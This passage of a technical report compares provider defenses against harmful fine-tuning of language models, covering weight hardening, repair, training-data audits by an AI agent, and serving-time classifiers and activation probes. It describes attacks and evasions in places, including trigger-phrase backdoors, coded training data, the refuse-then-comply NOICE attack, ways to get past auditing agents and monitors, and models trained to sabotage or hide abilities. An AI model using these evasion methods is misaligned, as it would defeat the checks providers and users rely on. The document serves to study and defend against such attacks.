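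The scheme depends on the hardened model, because only a model that still tends to refuse the bomb request gives the recipe a low score. L_refusal protects that tendency as the model's weights change. In the test with 20% harmful data, flattening alone reduced Llama-2-7B's harmful-response rate from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the example weights lowered it to 4.4%, and then adding L_refusal, to 1.2%.

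### Repairing the weights afterward

Repair leaves the customer's job alone and changes its result. The simplest method averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

θ_final = μ · θ_tuned + (1 − μ) · θ_safe.

With LoRA this is easy, because the original weights W are common to both models. The average is W + μBA, so the provider only has to scale down the customer's add-on. The average is also the point that minimizes

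μ · (distance from θ_tuned)² + (1 − μ) · (distance from θ_safe)².

Averaging makes the same kind of compromise as the training penalty, but uses distance from each model in place of the two losses. In the one-weight example, θ_tuned is 1 and θ_safe is 0, so averaging with μ = 0.5 gives θ = 0.5, the same result as a penalty with λ = 1 during training. In a real model, distance is only a rough guide to behavior. Scaling down the whole add-on also weakens harmless changes that helped the task.

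Antidote tries to be more selective. The provider uses a set of harmful prompts and responses to score each weight by its importance to harmful answers, then removes the highest-scoring weights without retraining the model. Removing more weights may make the model safer, but it can also make the model worse at the customer's task.

Repair has a practical advantage over hardening because the provider can see what fine-tuning did to the model before choosing a remedy. The provider can also repair models already in service. But a repair can only target damage that its test examples reveal. If a customer has tied harmful behavior to a secret phrase, prompts without the phrase may not show which weights are responsible.

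Antidote did poorly in a test by Goel and colleagues, who developed a rival defense. They fine-tuned five models for 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples, and Antidote then reduced the models' harmful-response rates only from about 97% to between 59% and 64%. The test was severe, and Antidote may work better on models that have lost less of their safety training.

### Results of three recent defenses

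The 2026 studies of Antibody, adaptive regularization and the hybrid defense used different attacks and safety measures, so their figures cannot be used to rank the three defenses. Antibody's main results are for fine-tuning on math tasks with 20% harmful data, while those for adaptive regularization are for fine-tuning on entirely harmful data.

| | Antibody | Adaptive regularization | Hybrid defense |
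|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Nguyen and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | Akram and colleagues |
| Models | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Five models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Llama-2-7B |
| Harmful share of training data | 0% to 25% | 0% to 9%, 50% and 100% | 100% |
| Before the job | No comparison | 0.3% to 8.7% harmful responses | 10 of 10 prompts refused |
| After an undefended job | 14.5% to 32.1% harmful | 96.3% to 97.3% harmful | No undefended run |
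| After a defended job | 0.6% to 1.2% harmful | 1.7% to 9.1% harmful | 2 of 10 prompts refused |
| Task performance against undefended training | 0.7 to 4.2 points higher | About 2 points lower on mixed data | Not measured |
| Added training cost | Hardening takes 5.8 hours, up from 1.0; each job takes 0.46 hours, up from 0.26 | Up to 17.5% more time; 5% to 102% more peak memory | About four passes per hardening step, up from one |

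Antibody did particularly well on a task close to the insurer's, sorting news articles into four categories. Llama-2-7B's harmful-response rate was 34.6% after undefended training and 1.2% with Antibody, while accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.3%. The defense was much weaker on general instructions, where the harmful-response rate fell only from 39.5% to 24.2% and the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer fell from 61.4% to 58.1%.

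Nguyen and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason for the difference. Training on a harmless example has little effect on the model's response to a harmful one when the two are dissimilar. A news-sorting example looks nothing like a request for malware, but an everyday "how do I" question is phrased much like one. Customers who want a general assistant may therefore get less protection than the insurer.

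Combining older methods can also work well. Hardening Llama-2-7B with Booster and then training it with Lisa brought its average harmful-response rate across three tasks to 1.8%, compared with 1.3% for Antibody. For Gemma-2-9B, the combination did better than Antibody, at 2.7% compared with 4.7%. Defending the model at both stages may matter more than the details of either method.

The most useful tests of adaptive regularization mix harmful examples with ordinary instructions. When 1% to 9% of the examples were harmful, undefended models gave harmful responses to between 63% and 95% of requests, while defended models did so for between 1% and 9%.

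The test on entirely harmful data gives little evidence about whether adapting the penalty helps. Goel and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with fixed multipliers of 0.1 for the task and 0.9 for the penalty. The models' harmful-response rates were 9.3% and 6.7%, almost identical to the 9.1% and 6.7% with the adaptive version. This is expected because a good critic gives every harmful batch a high score, which keeps the adaptive multipliers near the fixed ones.

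Adaptation should help most when the data is harmless and the penalty can relax, but the model may then lose some of its protection. After training on math problems alone, Phi-3.5-mini's harmful-response rate rose from about 1.4% to 29.0% without the defense and 19.0% with it. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were much lower, at 12.3% without the defense and 2.7% with it. A critic designed to detect harmful intent is unlikely to flag a math problem, even when training on it weakens refusals. For an honest customer like the insurer, this weakness matters more than any in the harmful-data test.

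Akram and colleagues measured the safety of the responses' content separately from refusals. They rated the content with OpenAI's moderation score, which is lower for safer text, and counted refusals by searching for standard refusal phrases. After the attack, the hybrid had the safest content, with a score of 0.315, but refused only 2 of the 10 test prompts. Booster alone scored 0.401 and refused 5, so the two measures rank these defenses differently.

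A model that answers a dangerous question with something vague or useless can do well on content and badly on refusals. A provider might accept that in a product where visible refusals do not matter, but would have less reason to expect the model to stay safe if a customer trained it again.

The hybrid's test is too small to show which method is better. Akram and colleagues ran each setting once, and a second run of the same hybrid refused 4 prompts instead of 2. They say the difference between 2 and 5 refusals is not statistically significant. Still, all the models refused all 10 prompts before the attack, and even the best one refused only half of them after one epoch of training on 500 harmful examples.

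### The argument for policy A

In a policy brief dated January 8, 2024, two years before the three defenses above, Stanford HAI wrote that developers "need to increase their investment" in preventing safety loss during fine-tuning. It also warned that no existing method was guaranteed to work. The recommendation doesn't put prevention ahead of monitoring, so a provider could follow it while also paying for output monitors.

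The stronger claim, that the next month of engineering time should go into the weights, rests on three premises:

1. The provider controls training, so it can protect every model that a customer makes.
2. Safe weights protect every later use of the model.
3. The protection costs the customer little in task performance.

The provider controls the training code and can use it to weaken backdoors. Goel and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' attack with a secret phrase, using 150 examples with the phrase and 150 without it. When the phrase was present, four of the five models answered between 90% and 95% of harmful requests without a defense, and between 4% and 18% with adaptive regularization. A provider would struggle to find such a phrase by testing the finished model, so weakening its effect during training is an advantage.

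The training data in that experiment contained harmful requests in plain language, which the critic could detect. The defense worked less consistently when the data looked innocent. In a repeat of the "absolutely obedient agent" attack with 100 examples, it reduced the harmful-response rate from 19.7% to 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 22.8% to 16.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Neither experiment involved an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs data to defeat it. Akram and colleagues list this gap among their study's limitations. Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on 100 harmful examples from a source not used during hardening, and these still received lower scores than the harmless examples. This is encouraging for unfamiliar data, but the harmful examples were not written to raise their scores.

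An attacker who understood Antibody's scoring might write harmful requests in a private code. If the model did not detect the harm, it would probably not favor a refusal, and the examples could get full weight. Nguyen and colleagues describe another attack, NOICE, which trains a model to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. A defense that mainly protects the opening words of a response could leave this behavior almost unchanged.

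Defenses can also fail when customers control the training settings. Antibody's protection began to fail at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate in its main tests. That rate is not extreme, since Goel and colleagues used it as their standard. A provider could cap the learning rate, but some legitimate jobs might then need more epochs to reach the same quality, and longer training can also weaken protection.

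A model that refuses a harmful request does not need a classifier to catch a harmful answer. It refuses wherever the provider deploys it, even if a monitor fails or an engineer switches the monitor off by mistake. Adaptive regularization also adds no computation after deployment, because the critic runs only during training.

But this benefit extends only to the safety behavior that survives fine-tuning, and the largest model in the three studies has just 9 billion parameters. A defense tuned on such small models may not work on the much larger ones that providers sell. Hardening one of those larger models would also take substantial training, which the provider would have to repeat for each new release.

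Whether a model's weights count as safe also depends on the test and how it is scored. Adaptive regularization reduced harmful responses on five different sets of requests, which suggests that its benefit isn't limited to one test. On one of those sets, though, defended Phi-3.5-mini had a harmful-response rate of 1.7% under one scoring method and 13.3% under another. The tests also consist of harmful requests, so they could miss emergent misalignment.

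A model may go through further fine-tuning jobs later, and a defense that survived one job may not survive more. The provider would at least have to apply its constraint each time. These methods also assume that the customer supplies answers for the model to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues leave reinforcement fine-tuning to future work, so a provider offering it cannot assume that Antibody would help.

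The best evidence for the premise that these defenses do little harm to task performance is that Antibody improved accuracy on every sorting and math task in its main comparisons. Harmful examples teach a model nothing about sorting news articles, so reducing their influence can give useful ones more influence. Hardening may also help, since accuracy on the math task rose from 12.2% to 15.8% even with no harmful data. Both scores are still too low for most customers to want either model.

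When trained on mixed data, models defended with adaptive regularization did slightly worse on everyday instructions than models trained ordinarily. Across five models and five shares of harmful data, the defended model did worse in 21 of 25 comparisons, with an average preference rate of 69.3% instead of 71.3%. Goel and colleagues describe performance as similar to that of ordinary training, with slight gains at higher shares of harmful data, which is more favorable than their results show. A loss of 2 points might be worth accepting to remove most harmful responses.

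Adaptive regularization beat ordinary fine-tuning in all five math comparisons, but in four of them, fine-tuning on math problems made the model worse at math. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 79.4% before fine-tuning, 73.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.2% after fine-tuning with the defense. A penalty that keeps a model close to where it started will naturally help when training makes the model worse. A better test of how much the defense hurts task performance would use a task that the original model does badly and that fine-tuning clearly improves.

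Memory could also become a problem for ordinary jobs. Goel and colleagues store the original model's outputs in advance so that they don't have to run it again at every step. For 300 examples of 2,048 tokens each, the stored outputs take about 74 gigabytes. At that length, 5,000 examples would take more than a terabyte. Claims letters are usually shorter, though, and a provider could compress the outputs or use extra compute to recompute them.

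The insurer might first notice the trade-off if some of its claims letters contain threats and it wants the model to send them to a security team. A model trained to refuse violent content may give a refusal a fairly high probability in response to such a letter. Antibody would then reduce the letter's weight in training, and adaptive regularization might raise the penalty on its batch. As a result, the model could learn to sort ordinary claims very well but learn least from the threatening letters, which matter most. The provider could exempt such letters from the defense, but a malicious customer could then present its own harmful examples as letters to be sorted.

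## Screening the data and testing the model before release

A pre-release check doesn't change the model's weights and finishes before any user sends a request, so it belongs to neither policy and a provider can combine it with either. Under policy A, a failed test means the training-time defense did not work. Under policy B, the provider already expects that a fine-tuned model may stop refusing harmful requests, so the check is more useful for finding customers who meant to cause harm.

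### What Microsoft and OpenAI check

Microsoft tests the finished model's replies for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in the training file. It describes this test for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but doesn't mention GPT-4.1, o4-mini or the open models that its customers can now fine-tune. The service logs only whether the model is deployable. This protects the private details in the insurer's letters, but if Microsoft later suspects a problem with the model, it has no record of how close the model came to failing.

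OpenAI's 13 categories are broader and include propaganda and sensitive data. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company checks all fine-tuned models. OpenAI suggests that customers use the results to decide what data to add before training again. Most of the categories concern obviously harmful content, so a model that gives confident bad advice on ordinary questions might pass. Neither company's guide gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. OpenAI's checks will also matter less soon, because the company will stop taking new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, and retire GPT-4.1 and all its fine-tuned versions on January 14.

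Some customers have complained on OpenAI's forum that the checks reject harmless work. In a thread titled *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI refused to train GPT-4.1-mini on a file it had accepted for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file, even at a threshold of 0.001. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model being trained to plan data analyses passed the safety test, then failed it after a second run with the same data and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

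These are anecdotes about files that outsiders cannot inspect, so they do not show how often OpenAI rejects harmless jobs. If the first customer is right, though, OpenAI screens training files with something other than its public moderation model, and customers cannot use that model to predict whether a file will pass.

### Why screening one example at a time fails

A simple data screen gives each example a harm score and rejects the file if too many scores are high. This works when the harm lies in individual examples, such as a bomb recipe among the claims letters. But it can miss harmful patterns that the model learns from the file as a whole. Qi and colleagues' "absolutely obedient agent" conversations taught the model to obey, even though each conversation was harmless on its own.

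If a malicious customer submits only examples that an honest customer might also have submitted, the file's scores will look like those of an honest file, whether the provider counts the high scores, averages them or looks only at the highest. Lowering the threshold does not help, because it rejects honest files as often as malicious ones. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* demonstrates attacks of this kind and concludes that the weakness is fundamental to checking samples one by one. The same argument applies to checks on single requests and responses while the model is in use.

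Such a screen can miss adversarial examples and flag harmless ones. Egler and colleagues hid ten adversarial examples among 990 from HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpful answers. OpenAI's moderation model flagged none of the ten, though it flags about 11% of HelpSteer, including a passage about the fear of death. A provider that rejected the file for its flagged examples would have been right only by chance, because it would also have rejected the harmless HelpSteer file.

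### An agent that investigates the job

In October 2025, Egler and colleagues published an alternative in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, uses tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and rates its risk from 0 to 10. The agent reads examples from the training file and works out what they might teach the model. It then asks the original and fine-tuned models questions that test for this and compares their answers. In one audit, it copied an unusual system prompt from the training file and asked both models for a phishing email. The original model refused, but the fine-tuned model wrote the email.

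The study covered eight attacks, all of which the researchers had carried out through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service:

- two that use a special system prompt to unlock harmful answers
- two that teach the model a code
- insecure programming answers, with and without a trigger phrase
- the ten examples hidden in HelpSteer
- lists of numbers written by a misaligned model, which can pass on its misalignment to a model trained on them

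The five benign jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of benign ones per set.

In the table, "questions" means the agent can query both models. The standard test is HEx-PHI's 330 harmful prompts. In the tailored test, the agent rewrites those prompts to suit the attack it suspects, for example by adding a trigger phrase. For the summaries, another model reads the whole file in chunks and reports anything suspicious. Python lets the agent run code, which it uses mostly to encode and decode messages.

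| Tools | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
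| Data, questions, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, tailored test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught each attack at least some of the time, including both codes, and did worst on the lists of numbers.

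Reading the training data helped most. An agent that could only question the models did little better than chance, because it had nothing to guide its questions. Replacing the standard test with the tailored one raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7% overall, and detection with no false positives rose from 1.9% to 45.3%. The summaries helped the agent find the ten hidden examples, which it could easily miss when reading a few lines at a time.

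The effect of Python is harder to believe. Adding it raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, but by less than one point at 5%, and the AUROC did not change. More likely, a few benign audits happened to get very high scores in the runs without Python, which raised the threshold. The 56.2% figure is just as fragile, because detection with all the tools falls to 6.2% if the provider tolerates no false positives among the 100 benign audits. Data, questions and the tailored test look safer, since they caught 45.3% under that stricter rule.

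### What five benign jobs can show

The 1% false-positive rate here is one false alarm in 100 audits, but those audits covered only five different jobs. Auditing the same Kashmiri model 20 times gives good evidence about that model but very little about other customers' models. If one harmless job in five had a feature that reliably made the agent raise a false alarm, a random sample of five jobs would include no such job about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the study would miss the problem.

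Egler and colleagues also used the same audits to compare nine sets of tools, choose the threshold and report the results. The best of the nine results is probably partly due to luck, so detection would probably be somewhat lower on new jobs.

On the other hand, they chose difficult benign jobs. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The agent also gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. A provider whose customers mostly sort letters might see fewer false alarms. But a more capable agent could raise new false alarms, because it may find a way to get harmful answers from a model that is no worse than the original.

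The cheapest useful version of the audit used only the training data and questions. It took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs themselves, and it caught 20.3% of malicious jobs at a 1% false-positive rate. Egler and colleagues say the other tools add time and cost, but they do not give a price for the full set.

Repeating the cheap audit may be a better use of money. In one experiment, ten agents each audited the job, and another agent read their reports and investigated further. When the agents had only the data and questions, this method caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Ten audits at $1 each, plus the final one, would cost a little under a tenth as much as an average job.

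The detection rate also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. A newer model than Claude Sonnet 4 might do better, but malicious customers can also adapt. They could use patterns the agent doesn't recognize, or tell the agent in the file itself that the data is safe. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, though they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

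### When nearly every customer is honest

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. At the study's headline rates, the audit catches about 6 of the malicious jobs (10 × 0.562) and flags about 100 of the harmless ones (9,990 × 0.01), so only about 5% of its alarms are correct.

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate and on how many customers are malicious. The second row below uses the study's 60.1% detection rate at 5% false positives. The third assumes detection would stay at 56.2% with a tenth as many false positives, which nobody has shown.

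| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Malicious jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 6 | 500 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |

With 10 malicious jobs, an audit would need a false-positive rate of about 0.056%, or one false alarm per 1,800 harmless jobs, for half its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that an audit has a false-positive rate that low, a provider would have to run it on more than 5,000 different harmless jobs without a false alarm.

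If the provider blocked every flagged job, it would stop 6 malicious customers but also deny about 100 honest ones their models. It could do better by having a person review each flagged job. At an hour each, the 106 reviews would take one person about 13 working days, which is manageable for 10,000 jobs. The reviewer can check the agent's report, which includes the prompts it used and the answers it got. If fine-tuning accidentally made the insurer's model stop refusing harmful requests, the reviewer can offer to repair the model or ask the insurer to clean up its training file, and would have no reason to close the account.

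A second audit could also reduce false alarms. If its errors were independent of the first audit's, it would leave about 3 malicious jobs and 1 harmless one flagged. The errors probably aren't independent, since a harmless file that looks suspicious to the agent once is likely to look suspicious again. Another option is to serve the flagged model under a stricter monitor instead of blocking it.

None of these responses helps with the malicious jobs that the audit misses. Some attacks are harder to catch than average, and a well-informed attacker would choose one of those. A customer whose job fails can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 43.8% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 82% of the time. The provider should therefore count each customer's rejected jobs. When it suspects an attack, it could also say less about why it rejected the job, though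 this would leave some honest customers as puzzled as those on OpenAI's forum.

### Later audits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, giving each a known habit, and then trained a single LoRA add-on to make such copies describe their habits. An auditor can attach the add-on to a new fine-tuned model and ask the model whether it behaves unusually.

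The method was tested on nine models trained to answer harmful requests in code. Another program turned each model's answers into five guesses about that model's hidden behavior, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. The method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. It identified that the models did not refuse harmful requests, but none of the guesses mentioned the codes.

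That figure looks close to Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, but all nine models were malicious, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on on models that deliberately hide their abilities. It reported this behavior in 33.0% of answers from two such models and in 15.8% of answers from similar models without the behavior. A provider would have to check these reports before acting on them. They may work best as leads for an auditing agent. On a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, an agent with the add-on identified 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The provider would also have to train a new add-on for each model it offers for fine-tuning.

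An auditor can also look at how training changed the weights, as in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026). This method compares a job's weight changes with those from earlier jobs whose data the auditor knows. When 5% of the training taught a model to comply with harmful requests, the method distinguished it from benign models with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was 0.998 against models trained on the same prompts answered with refusals, so the method detects more than the topic of the data. These scores are very good, but a provider would still need to know how many attacks the method catches at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,800.

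Customers can delete their training files after a job, which makes a later audit harder. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a way to look for planted bias without the file, by comparing the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on a list of candidate tasks. The list has to include the task the attacker tampered with, so the auditor still needs a good idea of which tasks to check.

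In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested their company's pre-release audit (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior, so a customer's secret trigger would be harder to catch. Two benign models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since an auditor that wrongly flags one harmless model in five would still clear both 64% of the time.

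## Classifiers that check the model while it is served

The monitors that policy B relies on differ in what they read and in how early they can act.

### How each monitor works

An input classifier reads each request before the model answers. It is usually a language model fine-tuned for this one task. The provider's software puts the request into a template that describes the task, and the classifier's score is the probability it gives to the label "harmful". If the score reaches the threshold, the request is not sent to the served model. This stops a plain request for a weapon recipe. But the classifier checks only the request, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless question. For example, a misaligned model may answer "How do I make a quick buck?" with a plan for fraud.

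After each token the model writes, an output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The provider cuts the reply off if this score passes a threshold, such as 0.8. A reply about a poison might score 0.03 after a first sentence of general chemistry, 0.4 when it names a restricted ingredient and 0.85 when it gives quantities. The user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen, so the score has to pass the threshold before the useful details appear.

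An output classifier checks what the user will receive, even if the request looked innocent. But if it reads only the reply, it may lack the context to judge it. For example, the reply "Yes, use twice as much" could be about flour or a poison.

An activation probe reads the served model's internal states instead of text. At each token, the model computes a state h, a list of several thousand numbers. The probe turns h into a probability of harm:

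p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number. To train the probe, the provider runs the model on labeled examples, records the states, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels. Suppose h has only three numbers, w = (2, −1, 0.5), and b = −1. A state of (1.5, 0.2, 0.4) gives z = 2 and p = 0.88, while a state of (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) gives z = −0.9 and p = 0.29.

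A single token, such as "explosion" in a letter about a faulty boiler, can produce a misleading score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages z over 16 tokens when training a probe at Anthropic. If one token has z = 6 and the other 15 have z = −3, the average is about −2.4 and p falls from 0.998 to 0.08.

Averaging over a whole document causes the opposite problem, because one harmful paragraph barely changes the average of a long file. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Their better designs use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. Google has since deployed probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini, but the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

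Probes need very little extra computation, because the model already produces the internal states they use. They may also detect harm that is not obvious from the text, though a customer's fine-tuning can change those states.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) gave the first full account of guarding a model this way. The researchers started with a "constitution," a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids instructions for purifying restricted ones. A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.

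The researchers created more examples from these by translating and paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). They also had a model write new jailbreaks. After adding a large pool of harmless text, they fine-tuned one language model to classify inputs and another to score outputs token by token.

The researchers then offered outsiders up to $15,000 per report for attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all such questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated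 4,720 hours. Nine reports contained qualifying answers to more than six questions, but none contained qualifying answers to all ten.

The prototype was too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the attackers' prompts:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
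|---|---:|
| Helpful-only model | 16% |
| Model with refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model has a low rate, probably because the attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards. Refusal training made little difference to these attacks, but the attackers were trying to get around it, so its effect on ordinary users could be much larger. The helpful-only model was never run with the classifiers, so the comparison most relevant to policy B is missing.

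The researchers made a practical version by using smaller classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanding the list of allowed content and resetting the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. Jailbreaks generated by software, including kinds left out of the classifiers' training, succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

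The study's best-known results therefore come from two systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the figures for refusals and added compute come from the version that faced only automated attacks. Anthropic later reported in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that a bug bounty program had found one universal jailbreak.

In January 2026, Anthropic presented a successor to the 2025 system that uses far less compute. A probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that reads the request and the reply together. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues also report that participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

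Both generations guarded against jailbreaks of ordinary models, not of models that a customer had fine-tuned. The attackers could write any prompt, but they could not train the model as a malicious customer could.

### The argument for policy B

A model on a provider's server can cause harm only through its outputs, so checking every output covers every route to harm. Fine-tuning also leaves a separate classifier unchanged, whatever the customer's training file contains. When someone discovers a new attack, the provider can update the classifier to protect thousands of fine-tuned models without retraining any of them.

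Redwood Research's January 2024 post *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* makes a similar argument about the use of ordinary models, served through an API, for biological weapons and large-scale cybercrime. The plan combines several monitors with human review of the most suspicious requests and bans for anyone caught. Redwood Research would still train the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but does not consider this essential.

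The monitors don't need to be very accurate, on this view, because an attacker needs a lot of help. Suppose that building a biological weapon takes 100 requests and that the monitors catch each one with a probability of 5%. The chance of catching the attacker before the last request is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

This calculation assumes that every request has an independent 5% chance of being caught. A monitor might instead always detect 5% of the possible disguises and never detect the rest. An attacker who picks one disguise at random and keeps using it would then have a 95% chance of getting all 100 answers. The argument also applies only to harms that take many requests. A single answer can help someone write a phishing email or hurt themselves, and banning the user afterward does not undo the harm.

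Redwood Research itself treats fine-tuning as a complication, because a customer could train a model on knowledge that the monitors lack, such as the properties of an obscure compound whose name the classifier doesn't recognize. The post suggests that providers could offer fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. So even this argument for relying on monitors does not fully apply to policy B.

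### Harmful outputs that look harmless

Checking every output protects people only if the monitor can detect the harm. Anthropic's published tests cover weapons, and Google's probes cover cyberattacks. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and it can block the user or delay a reply while it runs further checks. It says it may currently restrict users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI's customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are older than GPT-5.

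Refusal training covers many more harms than a weapons classifier does. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals to help with fraud, harassment and stalking, the classifier does not replace them. A provider can add a general moderation model for everyday harms, but someone still has to list those harms and supply examples.

Some harmful outputs would not appear on any such list, including many that come from emergent misalignment, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports in reinforcement learning. To catch an insecure program, a monitor has to find the flaw in it. If the insurer's model wrongly tells a claimant that a deadline has passed, the reply contains no violence, abuse or dangerous instructions, and the monitor needs the actual deadline to catch the error.

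A probe might help here. The same study found an internal feature, which the researchers associate with a "toxic persona," that separates misaligned models from aligned ones. It sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. But the feature shows that something is wrong with the model as a whole, while a serving-time monitor has to decide which replies to stop. Policy A also has trouble with these harms, because refusals do not stop them.

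Agents create another gap because their outputs include commands to tools such as a database search or a payment system. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that a series of actions that each look harmless can together cause harm. Suppose the insurer lets its model look up policies, update bank details and approve payments. Each command is routine, but changing a claimant's bank details just before approving a payment could be theft.

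A monitor that reads one message at a time would miss this, but one that reads the whole session might catch it. Even then, the tools may run on the insurer's own systems, so the provider may not see whether the claimant asked for the change. For actions like payments, the insurer could require human approval, which protects it even if every monitor fails.

### How classifiers perform when the model has lost its refusals

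The customer's training doesn't change the weights of a separate classifier, so this part of the argument for policy B holds as long as the provider doesn't adapt the classifier to the customer. The provider might want to adapt it, for instance to stop false alarms on the insurer's letters. But such a classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model, and more training could weaken it too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tests this risk by fine-tuning three widely used safety classifiers on 2,000 examples from Alpaca.

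An unchanged classifier may do worse when the model it checks changes, because it then has different text to classify. Few studies published in 2026 measure classifiers on fine-tuned models, and those that do mostly test them on prompts instead of replies.

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on ordinary tasks. Average harmful-response rates rose from under 5% to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the test. The researchers argue that a general-purpose classifier may miss failures specific to one fine-tuned model. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, on three sets of harmful prompts, and it missed 6.5%, 6.7% and 53.6% of the prompts in the respective sets.

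However, these figures do not test the claim, because Llama Guard was given only the prompts and would have classified them the same way whichever model was about to answer. The comparison also counts each missed prompt as a failure, even if the model would have refused it. The 53.6% figure comes from the same collection that supplied training data for the researchers' own monitor, and they consider the other two sets a fairer comparison.

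The HyperSafe monitor is a small network that uses the fine-tuned model's internal states to determine whether to refuse a prompt. A second network generates this monitor from the model's states on 50 sample prompts, so the provider does not have to train one for every customer. The monitor reduced harmful responses to below 1% on every fine-tuned model in the main test and lowered average task accuracy by less than one point.

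The loss was larger than average on sorting news articles, a task much like the insurer's. The fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy on this task fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, presumably because the monitor blocked some harmless articles. The test also used models fine-tuned on harmless data, and nobody tried to deceive the monitor.

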